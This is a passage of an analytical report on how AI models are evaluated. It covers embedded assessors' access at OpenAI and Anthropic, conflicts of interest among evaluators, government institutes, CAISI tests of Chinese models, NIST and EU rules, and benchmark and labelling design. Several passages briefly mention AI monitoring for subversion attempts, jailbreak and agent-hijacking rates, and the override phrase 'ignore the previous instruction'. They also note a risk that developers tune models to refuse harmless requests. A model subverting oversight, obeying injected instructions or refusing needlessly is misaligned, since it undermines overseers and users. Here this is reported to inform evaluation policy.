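OpenAI is offering the assessors substantial material, including checkpoints, source code and training data, but they will see much less than an employee does. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents,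 but got a single training run. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest candidates. If other employees approach Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff routinely ignore a certain alarm. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

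OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, but it agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce because Apollo can't tell what OpenAI has withheld. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argued that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. They are in dispute with OpenAI, but one of them had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors had to do this after Altman's promise.

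OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The agreements are a reasonable start for a pilot, but they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

### Why developers redact, and what access can prove

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. AI companies also fear that embedded staff could take secrets to rivals.

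The concern that a public report could serve as a roadmap is a good reason to leave out some details of AI research. But the company also has a commercial interest in hiding those details, so the concern doesn't justify letting it decide alone what to withhold. A second group could still examine the evidence in confidence.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses the related problem of getting useful results from the access that companies have promised. The 2026 assessments show why this is difficult. METR saw a great deal of data at Anthropic, but much of it was ambiguous. METR and Redwood saw OpenAI's code but could not tell from it whether the later fixes worked.

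Apollo has a harder task, because one of the claims it will assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One logged attempt would disprove the claim, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it, because Apollo's access covers only agreed models and periods. Supporting a claim about all internal use would also require evidence that the records are complete and that the monitors rarely miss anything.

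### Can evaluators be independent of the industry?

In two essays, Bak-Coleman argues that the Forum's members are too close to the companies they assess. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 28 November 2026) focuses on money and careers. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is the chief executive of Guidelight, who previously worked for OpenAI and for a charity that funds AI safety work.

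Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable person outside METR would have materially less trust in an assessment after reading the full details of the conflicts. He suggests imagining the same connections between oil companies, a charity and an environmental auditor, and expects that few people would call that auditor independent.

AEF-1 doesn't fully answer this objection. Its clause on control covers the tested company but not a donor who merely owns shares in it, and Bak-Coleman argues that the standard allows donors to hold such stakes without disclosing them. METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier developers doesn't cover investors either. However, Bak-Coleman documents connections between people and organisations without showing that any of them changed a result. It is also unclear which way any bias would run, because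 donors who fear AI may welcome alarming findings while shareholders prefer reassuring ones. But his main concern is whether the public can trust the arrangement, and the appearance of a conflict also matters for that trust.

In his second essay, from 3 December, Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 directly. The checklist question covers only simultaneous employment, so an evaluator who has just left the tested company, or is about to join it, can truthfully answer "no". He gives an example of each. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's risk report on four developers, including OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't include the earlier job. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job.

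This is Bak-Coleman's strongest point, although it applies more to the checklist than to the whole standard. The general duty in section 2.4 to disclose potential conflicts should cover both cases. His source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report, so METR did inform its readers. But a standard shouldn't depend on evaluators to volunteer the most obvious conflict. Disclosure also doesn't remove the conflict, and someone negotiating for a job at Anthropic should not help judge Anthropic.

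Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from doing the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

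Future access may be the hardest problem. A company may refuse to give access again to an evaluator who embarrasses it, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. The Forum's letter calls for protection against retaliation such as lawsuits and lost funding, but it does not mention a right to future access.

METR's experience offers some reassurance that criticising a developer doesn't always end the relationship. In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it criticised the report's analytical rigour. Three months later, Anthropic let METR begin the 11-week assessment. OpenAI likewise invited METR back after the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but for a narrower study than METR wanted. These cases can't show how often evaluators soften their criticism to protect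 such relationships.

Bak-Coleman reports only one response, from people involved in the Forum who pointed him to AEF-1 after his first essay. He also anticipated replies, for example that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold theirs. These would weaken the financial conflict but leave the personal ties. A practical defence is that many people who understand how developers train frontier models learnt it by working for one.

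### Remedies and their costs

Pooled funding would prevent an evaluator from depending on any single payer. Companies, governments or donors would pay into a common fund, and an independent board would distribute the money. Tech Policy Press published a plan for funding independent assessments, modeled on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began by inspecting steam boilers. The plan is to create trusted institutions before the first disaster. Companies could leave a voluntary fund after a bad result, but a compulsory one would need a law and give its board a great deal of power.

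Pooling also does little to make an evaluator independent if all the money comes from people with the same interests. METR already receives some money from pooled funds. Publishing a list of donors at least allows readers to judge how dependent an evaluator is on them. Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

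OpenAI chose all four of its current assessors. If a regulator or an independent board assigned evaluators instead, developers could no longer look for a lenient one. The central fault of the credit rating market was that companies could do this. But an assigned group may know less about the problem, and the developer would have to trust people it didn't choose with its secrets. Security checks would also take time, so the regulator or board would have to approve a list of evaluators long before a model is ready.

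Cooling-off periods would deal with recent employment and job offers. Many scientific journals already require authors to disclose past interests, and *PNAS* requires them to go back 48 months. Disclosure takes very little effort, but barring former employees from running tests for four years would exclude many of the people best able to interpret training records, and by then their knowledge would be out of date.

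The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a compromise in which an expert with a relevant financial tie may join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations that tie affects. A former OpenAI engineer could likewise explain the company's systems to an evaluation team without judging the result. A ban on job talks during an assessment and for some months afterwards would be easier to accept than a four-year exclusion, but it would still make evaluation organizations less attractive employers, since AI companies can offer much higher pay.

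Better reporting is the cheapest remedy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published a best-practice document in July with third-party evaluators in mind. For an embedded assessment, a useful report would state:

- who chose the question, who paid, and what else the evaluator receives, such as free tokens;
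- which models and periods the evaluator examined, and which requests for access the company refused;
- who selected the employees for interview, and whether anyone from the company was present;
- the evaluators' jobs and consulting work in recent years, and any job talks;
- which conclusions rest on evidence that the company redacted, and its reason for each redaction;
- whether the evaluator has retested the problems that the company says it fixed.

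Most of this information reveals nothing about how a model works, so companies would have little reason to object on grounds of secrecy. But a test can be poor even if the form is complete, and evaluators can report refused requests only if their contracts allow it.

Using several evaluators for the same question would help most when readers can't see the evidence. If each team has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, two independent teams have a 9% chance of both missing it. Teams that share methods, donors and former colleagues are likely to make the same mistakes, so the benefit would be smaller for them. The company would also have to give more outsiders access to its secrets and spend more staff time helping them.

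OpenAI's four assessors don't provide this kind of check, because each is studying a different question. For Anthropic, a second team could examine the unredacted data in confidence and publish only its own estimate of the acceleration, the uncertainty in that estimate and any disagreement with METR. Readers still wouldn't see the evidence, but they would know whether the 1.9-fold figure depended on one team's judgement.

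## How governments, laws and standards fix what is measured

Developers have mostly chosen their own outside evaluators, and often the questions those evaluators study. Governments can take over some of these choices in several ways.

| Route | How it makes a metric count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | A public institute spends its staff and money on some tests and not on others | The UK institute stopped working on bias in 2025 |
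| Technical standard | An official body describes how to run or report a test, and others follow it | The US draft guidance on benchmarks, AI 800-2 |
| Legal duty | A law obliges developers to test, with penalties if they don't | The EU's AI Act |
| Purchasing rule | A government buys only products that meet certain requirements | US contractors have to follow federal security guidance |
| International agreement | Several governments agree on a method or run the same test | Joint tests by a network of national institutes |

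A minister can change a government institute's agenda in a speech, but companies don't have to act on the institute's findings. A law takes years to pass and as long to correct.

### What left the UK institute's remit

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced in a speech at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

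Kyle's main reason was that the country had to control AI's most serious risks before it could enjoy the economic benefits. He also denied that much had changed. In a written statement reproduced in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he called security the priority the team had "always focussed on" and said that deciding what counts as bias was not central to its work.

That is hard to reconcile with the institute's history. LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* reports that Rishi Sunak founded it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. One of its first studies measured how a model's career advice changed with the wealth of a teenager's parents.

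Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change "disappointing" (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards*, 2025).

The institute has good reason to specialise, because researchers outside government can test for bias but lack its access to secret knowledge. But Kyle's statement assigned bias only to a programme that supports ways of reducing it and to general work on AI assurance, and neither includes a promise to test each new frontier model. A benefits office can no longer expect the institute to check whether a new model treats poorer applicants differently.

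### From safety to standards in Washington

The US followed on 3 June 2025, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement.

Lutnick's reason was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in MeriTalk). He promised both that these standards would no longer limit innovators and that the new centre would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards. Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

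The centre's daily work changed relatively little when it was renamed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would continue testing models and writing guidance. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as the continuation of the institute's core mission.

The White House's AI Action Plan made the bigger change in July 2025, when it directed the centre to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The plan also called for tests of how closely those models follow the Chinese state's narratives, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

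### Testing Chinese models for political content

The first result, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, appeared on 30 September 2025. It compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Many of the measures would interest a buyer in any country. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

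The evaluation also counted how often each model repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the US ones, though the rates were fairly low. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the US models.

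It is reasonable to measure whether a model misleads its users about politics, but the evaluators tested only for the Chinese government's narratives. Their questions can show that DeepSeek repeats that government's claims more often than GPT-5 does, but not whether GPT-5 repeats the US government's. Lutnick nevertheless presented the report as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Results for three models from one Chinese company can't support a claim about all foreign AI, which would include French and Canadian models.

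Chinese tests have political content too. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes CMMLU, a Chinese benchmark made of real exam questions. Its "security study" section includes questions on China's military and US military strategy. A high score on this section may show knowledge of the subject, agreement with the official answers, or both.

CAISI used its political metric again in November 2025, on Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* defines a "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic. (CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures are not comparable with those for DeepSeek two months earlier.)

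The page also labels this score a measure of censorship, which is a different construct. A model that refuses to discuss a protest is censored even if it never repeats an official claim about it, and a model can repeat such claims at length without refusing anything. A buyer would need separate figures for refusals and for repeated official claims.

### Two months behind, or eight

NIST's account of a later evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, contains no political score. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber skills, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek's own results had put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concludes that it performs like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

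Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's report did not include the last three benchmarks in this table.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating software into another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
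| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the first two but is 14 to 17 points behind on the others. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it built PortBench itself and kept it private. These steps protect against choosing benchmarks to get a flattering result and against leaked answers. They protect less against a suite that favors one country's models from the start, because CAISI also chose the fields to test.

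To combine the results, CAISI used a statistical model from school testing. It treats each AI model as a student with a capability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI then rescaled the capabilities so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 12. The calculation gives the five fields equal weight. A defence ministry would probably give cyber skills more, and the gap would change.

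The report found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the US model closest to it in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In the first DeepSeek evaluation, the cost comparison had favoured a US model. The report therefore isn't simply advocacy for US companies. An official evaluator that publishes unwelcome results gives readers a reason to trust its other findings, as long as it continues to publish such results.

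### A centre that stopped publishing

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, including in classified settings.

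In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. By then it had lost two directors in a few months. In the autumn it took its third name in 17 months, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which includes "Super Intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from 8 November, adds that officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials said this anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or soften findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre's budget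 is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's.

Both could be right, because a better-funded centre would find more problems and the White House could still decide which ones to make public. Secret results may help the agencies that read them, but a hospital choosing a model can't use them, and outside researchers can't check how the centre measured anything.

### What NIST's draft guidance asks for

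NIST has continued to publish guidance on how others should test. In January 2026, it released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks for language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge" and that organisations would adopt the draft's practices voluntarily.

The draft follows the order of an evaluation. Evaluators define what they want to measure and how they will use the result, choose benchmarks to match, run the tests, then analyse and report the results. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends automated benchmarks for structured tasks with stable answers that a program can verify, and considers them less suitable for subjective questions, changing conditions and work that people do with a model.

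Suppose a city wants a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. Under the draft, the city would start by stating the purpose of its evaluation, for example "to decide whether residents can rely on the answers without calling us". That purpose rules out a general knowledge test. A set of benefit questions with fixed answers would suit the draft's method, as long as someone updates the answers whenever the rules change. The city would need a study with people to find out whether anxious residents understand the replies.

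NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights groups praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible, but wanted NIST to strengthen and expand it. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University submitted research on how reliably AI agents perform. Sayash Kapoor, who also studies how agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that a final score may, for example, show that an agent booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake it made on the way.

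Other NIST projects give outsiders more say in what is measured. Its AI Technology Evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, tests leading models on data and tasks that organisations submit, without releasing the data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the first subjects. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a NIST draft from the summer, AI 200-2, which offers a four-stage method for organisations designing their own assessments.

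In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the renamed centre. Its 600 chemistry questions could serve either a harmless or a dangerous purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 models got about 67% right, and that models usually answered even when they recognised the danger. Scale presents the benchmark as a way to study how much a model helps a novice, but no novices take part, so it can measure that help only indirectly. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, an awkward connection for a company that builds official tests.

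The latest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about how to properly measure the help AI models give people. NIST published it on 24 November, and the consultation runs until 22 February.

None of these documents is binding yet, but government purchasing rules could make them so. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that federal contractors must follow some of NIST's security publications because the government's purchasing rules refer to them. In March 2026, CAISI began working on evaluation methods with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. If the GSA adopted AI 800-2, companies would have to follow it to win contracts, even without a vote in Congress.

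### What European law requires

The EU has gone furthest in making evaluation a legal duty. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't name any tests. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta, which refused to sign, has to show in some other way that it complies.

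Under the Code, signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination could therefore be assessed, but only if the developer identifies it as a risk on the scale that the Act covers.

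Developers choose the tests for each risk. The Code lists suitable kinds, such as question sets, red-teaming, simulations and uplift studies, and requires some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The tests must be valid and reproducible, and evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would.

Signatories must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions. They don't need any if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. They may also go ahead without them if they searched early and found nobody suitable, but must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the check on the newest risks, where the shortage is worst and a second opinion would be most useful.

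The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

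These powers answer the question Amba Kak asked at Bletchley Park about what happens when an evaluation finds harm. They also let the Commission overrule a developer's choice of test by running its own. How much that matters will depend on whether the Commission has enough skilled staff to run those tests.

### California's bills and the White House Accord

Two California bills from 2025, as introduced, would have set rules for those who check AI systems. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would have written its own plan for testing and reducing risks. Developers of certified models would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or damage the models caused. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct.

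SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to get tested, but it would also have let them look for a lenient certifier, as banks did with credit rating agencies. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from a careless certifier, though perhaps only after harm had occurred. AB 1405 would have made bad auditors easier to identify without improving the tests they use.

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

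Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes an agreement under which each company should monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities and for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that these controls work, as does an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Both report to a committee of independent board members, who make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't set a testing method or provide for a government auditor. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards among themselves.

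| Rule | Who picks the tests | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer, within the Code's requirements | Independent evaluators in most cases, and the Commission | The Commission can require changes, restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines |
| SB 813, as introduced | A private certifier, under a plan that the attorney general approves | The certifier, which the attorney general supervises | The model loses its certificate and the developer its legal defence |
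| AB 1405, as introduced | Not covered | Registered auditors | The public can report an auditor's misconduct; nothing happens to the model |
| White House Accord | The company, guided by standards that the companies agree on | An outside auditor and a committee of the company's board | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem; no legal penalty |

The accord's most useful feature is the board committee, because auditors can take concerns to it without going through the managers who want to release a model. The accord's weakness is that everyone in the chain works for the company or depends on it for work. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. By early November, the administration still hadn't said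 how it would monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and fund their work. It argues that safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by companies or vendors they select. This is overstated, because the UK and US institutes also test models, but it describes the accord fairly.

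An executive order from the same day gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence". If later rules apply only to systems that meet the definition, whoever writes the definition also decides which models need testing.

### What governments learned by testing together

National institutes have also tried to agree on methods by running the same tests. Their network held its first joint exercise in November 2024, and Singapore led a larger one early in 2025. Members tested two open models in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili, Telugu and English. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both a language model and human annotators judged the answers.

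The models' safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm, so a good result in English did not show that a model was safe in other languages. The automatic judge also varied in how well it agreed with people. If it misses more harmful advice in Telugu than in English, a model can look safer in Telugu than it is. The institutes concluded that evaluators need translations that fit the local culture, clearer instructions for annotators, and thoroughly tested judging prompts. For instance, a word-for-word translation of English slang for a scam might mean nothing to a Farsi speaker, and the model would then be answering a different question from the one asked in English.

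In the Kimi evaluation, an English-speaking government that tested only in its own language would have recorded a score of 7% and missed the score of 26% in Chinese.

A third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, with one part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cyberattacks. The members focused on problems with the tests rather than on ranking the models, because methods for testing agents were so new.

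Governments have been similarly cautious about writing standards. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a best-practice document in which ten members agreed on how to run automated tests. This is useful, but the document doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. It also leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, which produced many of the most important safety results of 2026.

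### Fixing a method in law too early

The DeepSeek V4 Pro results show why common standards are worth having. The model was either two or eight months behind its American competitors, depending on who picked the benchmarks. If every developer had to report results on a suite that someone else had chosen in advance, none could leave out the tests it did badly on.

Official evaluations can also keep flawed tests in use. The same CAISI evaluation included SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI had already reported serious faults in about a sixth of its problems. An official evaluator has a reason to keep an old test, because it allows comparisons with earlier models. A legislature would find it even harder to drop one. If Congress had written a minimum score on SWE-bench Verified into a purchasing rule in 2025, agencies might still be using a test that rejects some correct answers to choose software.

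Fixed pass marks also encourage developers to optimize for them. For example, a developer might make a model refuse harmless requests more often to reach a legal minimum for refusals.

Legislators can mostly avoid writing outdated tests into law by fixing only the parts of an evaluation that don't go out of date. A duty to report the model version, the test harness, the number of attempts and the margin of error would make sense whichever benchmark is in use. So would a regulator's right to repeat a test. The list of tests can go into guidance that officials revise every year, with each benchmark expiring on a set date unless somebody shows that it still works. The EU AI Act takes a similar approach, setting out the duty and leaving the detail to a code of practice.

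Flexible rules also have drawbacks. A "state of the art" requirement means little unless the regulator knows the field well enough to tell a developer that its method falls short, and that takes more money than the US centre has. Tests are also easy to remove from a list that is easy to update. The UK government dropped bias from its institute's work with a speech and a press release. Requiring public consultation and published reasons before a test is removed would delay useful corrections by a few months, but it would also make a minister explain who will do the measuring instead.

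## How experts, benchmark authors and the public shape the metrics

Benchmark authors decide which harms to include, who labels the answers, what to do when the labellers disagree and how to combine the results. Outsiders rarely object to these decisions because they look like technical details. When a minister makes a similar decision, such as dropping a test from an official list, people can see it and object.

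### How the mix of questions picks the winner

Suppose two chatbots take a safety test in which they should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Model A refuses 99% of the harmful requests and answers 80% of the harmless ones. Model B refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 98% of the harmless ones. Each model's score is the share of requests it handles correctly.

| Share of test items that are harmful | Model A | Model B |
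|---|---|---|
| Half | 89.5% | 94.0% |
| Two thirds | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 90% | 97.1% | 90.8% |

A is 9 points better on harmful items and 18 points worse on harmless ones, so it scores higher overall only when more than two thirds of the items are harmful. The models are the same in every row. By choosing the mix, the test's author decides, perhaps without noticing, whether a strict or a permissive model wins.

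Weights have the same effect. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds, A wins if the author counts a harmful answer as more than twice as bad as a needless refusal. Suppose a deployed chatbot receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. A gives 10 harmful answers and refuses about 200,000 harmless requests, while B gives 100 harmful answers and refuses about 20,000 harmless requests. Choosing A prevents 90 harmful answers but adds about 2,000 needless refusals for each one prevented. Few people would accept that to stop a chatbot from helping with exam cheating, but many would to stop it from helping someone build a biological weapon. Statistics can't settle how much inconvenience is justified to prevent a harm, but authors can at least publish both rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

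Averages can also hide poor results for a group of users. Suppose a safeguard blocks 98% of 900 harmful prompts in English and 50% of 100 in Telugu. The overall score is 93.2% and the average of the two languages' scores is 74%, but the figure that matters to Telugu speakers is 50%. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites experiments in which averaging over an unbalanced test hid weaknesses in the subjects with fewer questions.

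### Whose answers become the labels

Somebody has to decide whether a chatbot's reply is demeaning, since this can't be checked like the answer to a mathematics problem. One common method is to ask several people and take the majority view, but the result can depend on who is asked. Suppose 30% of men and 90% of women find a certain reply demeaning. A panel of 80 men and 20 women would rate it acceptable, with 42 people objecting, while a panel with 50 of each would rate it demeaning, with 60 objecting.

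Yu and colleagues describe a study in which men rated the same chatbot responses as less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the responses than liberal and White participants did. They warn that a majority vote can erase minority views and mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it. Benchmark authors can avoid this by reporting results for each group, but they then need larger panels, because a figure of 90% from only 20 women has a margin of error of about 13 points.

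Labellers sometimes disagree because the question is unclear. If a user asks a chatbot to explain why a policy forbids the phrase "ignore the previous instruction", one labeller might see an attack and another a quotation, even if they hold the same values. The benchmark author should then rewrite the item or the labelling instructions. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) recommends asking labellers separately whether the model did the task, followed the policy and created a visible risk, instead of asking for one pass/fail verdict. This makes it easier to see what they disagree about.

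When a language model does the labelling, its training adds another set of values. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers gave language models acting as judges modified definitions of safety. Applying the new definitions faithfully would have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only 5% on average. They followed the definitions much better when the researchers presented the task as neutral classification. So even if a group of citizens spent weeks agreeing on a definition of harm, the automatic judge could keep applying the one it learnt in training.

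A high rate of agreement with human labels doesn't rule this out. In Reynolds's pilot, 46 of 54 model outputs complied with the policy, so a judge that always answered "compliant" would have been right 85% of the time. The actual judge didn't match his risk label on any of the few outputs he considered risky. The pilot used only 18 test items and one person's labels, so it can't show how common such failures are, but evaluators should still report how often the judge catches the rare harmful cases.

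### What five benchmark developers think of benchmarks

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four then working in industry and one in academia. The interviewees hoped that benchmarks would measure progress, allow comparisons and hold companies to account, but they didn't know whether anyone used theirs for these purposes. One had published his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but still didn't know whether model developers had adopted it.

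Some of them also doubted the scores mean much. One thought companies often publish safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", since nothing happens to a model that does badly. Another worried a good score gives developers a false sense of safety. Those in industry based their own product decisions on red-teaming, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed models would soon learn any prompt he published, and estimated an expiry date for each dataset.

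Two of the developers saw disagreement between labellers as a problem to overcome. One of them had run training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling for mental health experts, and found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. A third developer called safety "definitely a subjective thing" and wanted benchmarks to cover the whole range of opinion, because stereotypes that matter in one part of the world may not matter in another.

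Both views can be right, depending on the question. If labellers disagree about whether a chatbot gave a dangerous dose of a drug, at least one of them is wrong, but perhaps nobody is wrong about whether a joke is insulting. Giving the labellers the missing facts and asking again is one way to tell the difference. Any disagreements this resolves were probably errors, and those that persist between groups probably reflect different values or experience. According to Li and colleagues, benchmark authors often set a minimum level of agreement and exclude borderline items. This makes the labels more consistent, but it removes many of the cases on which people's values differ.

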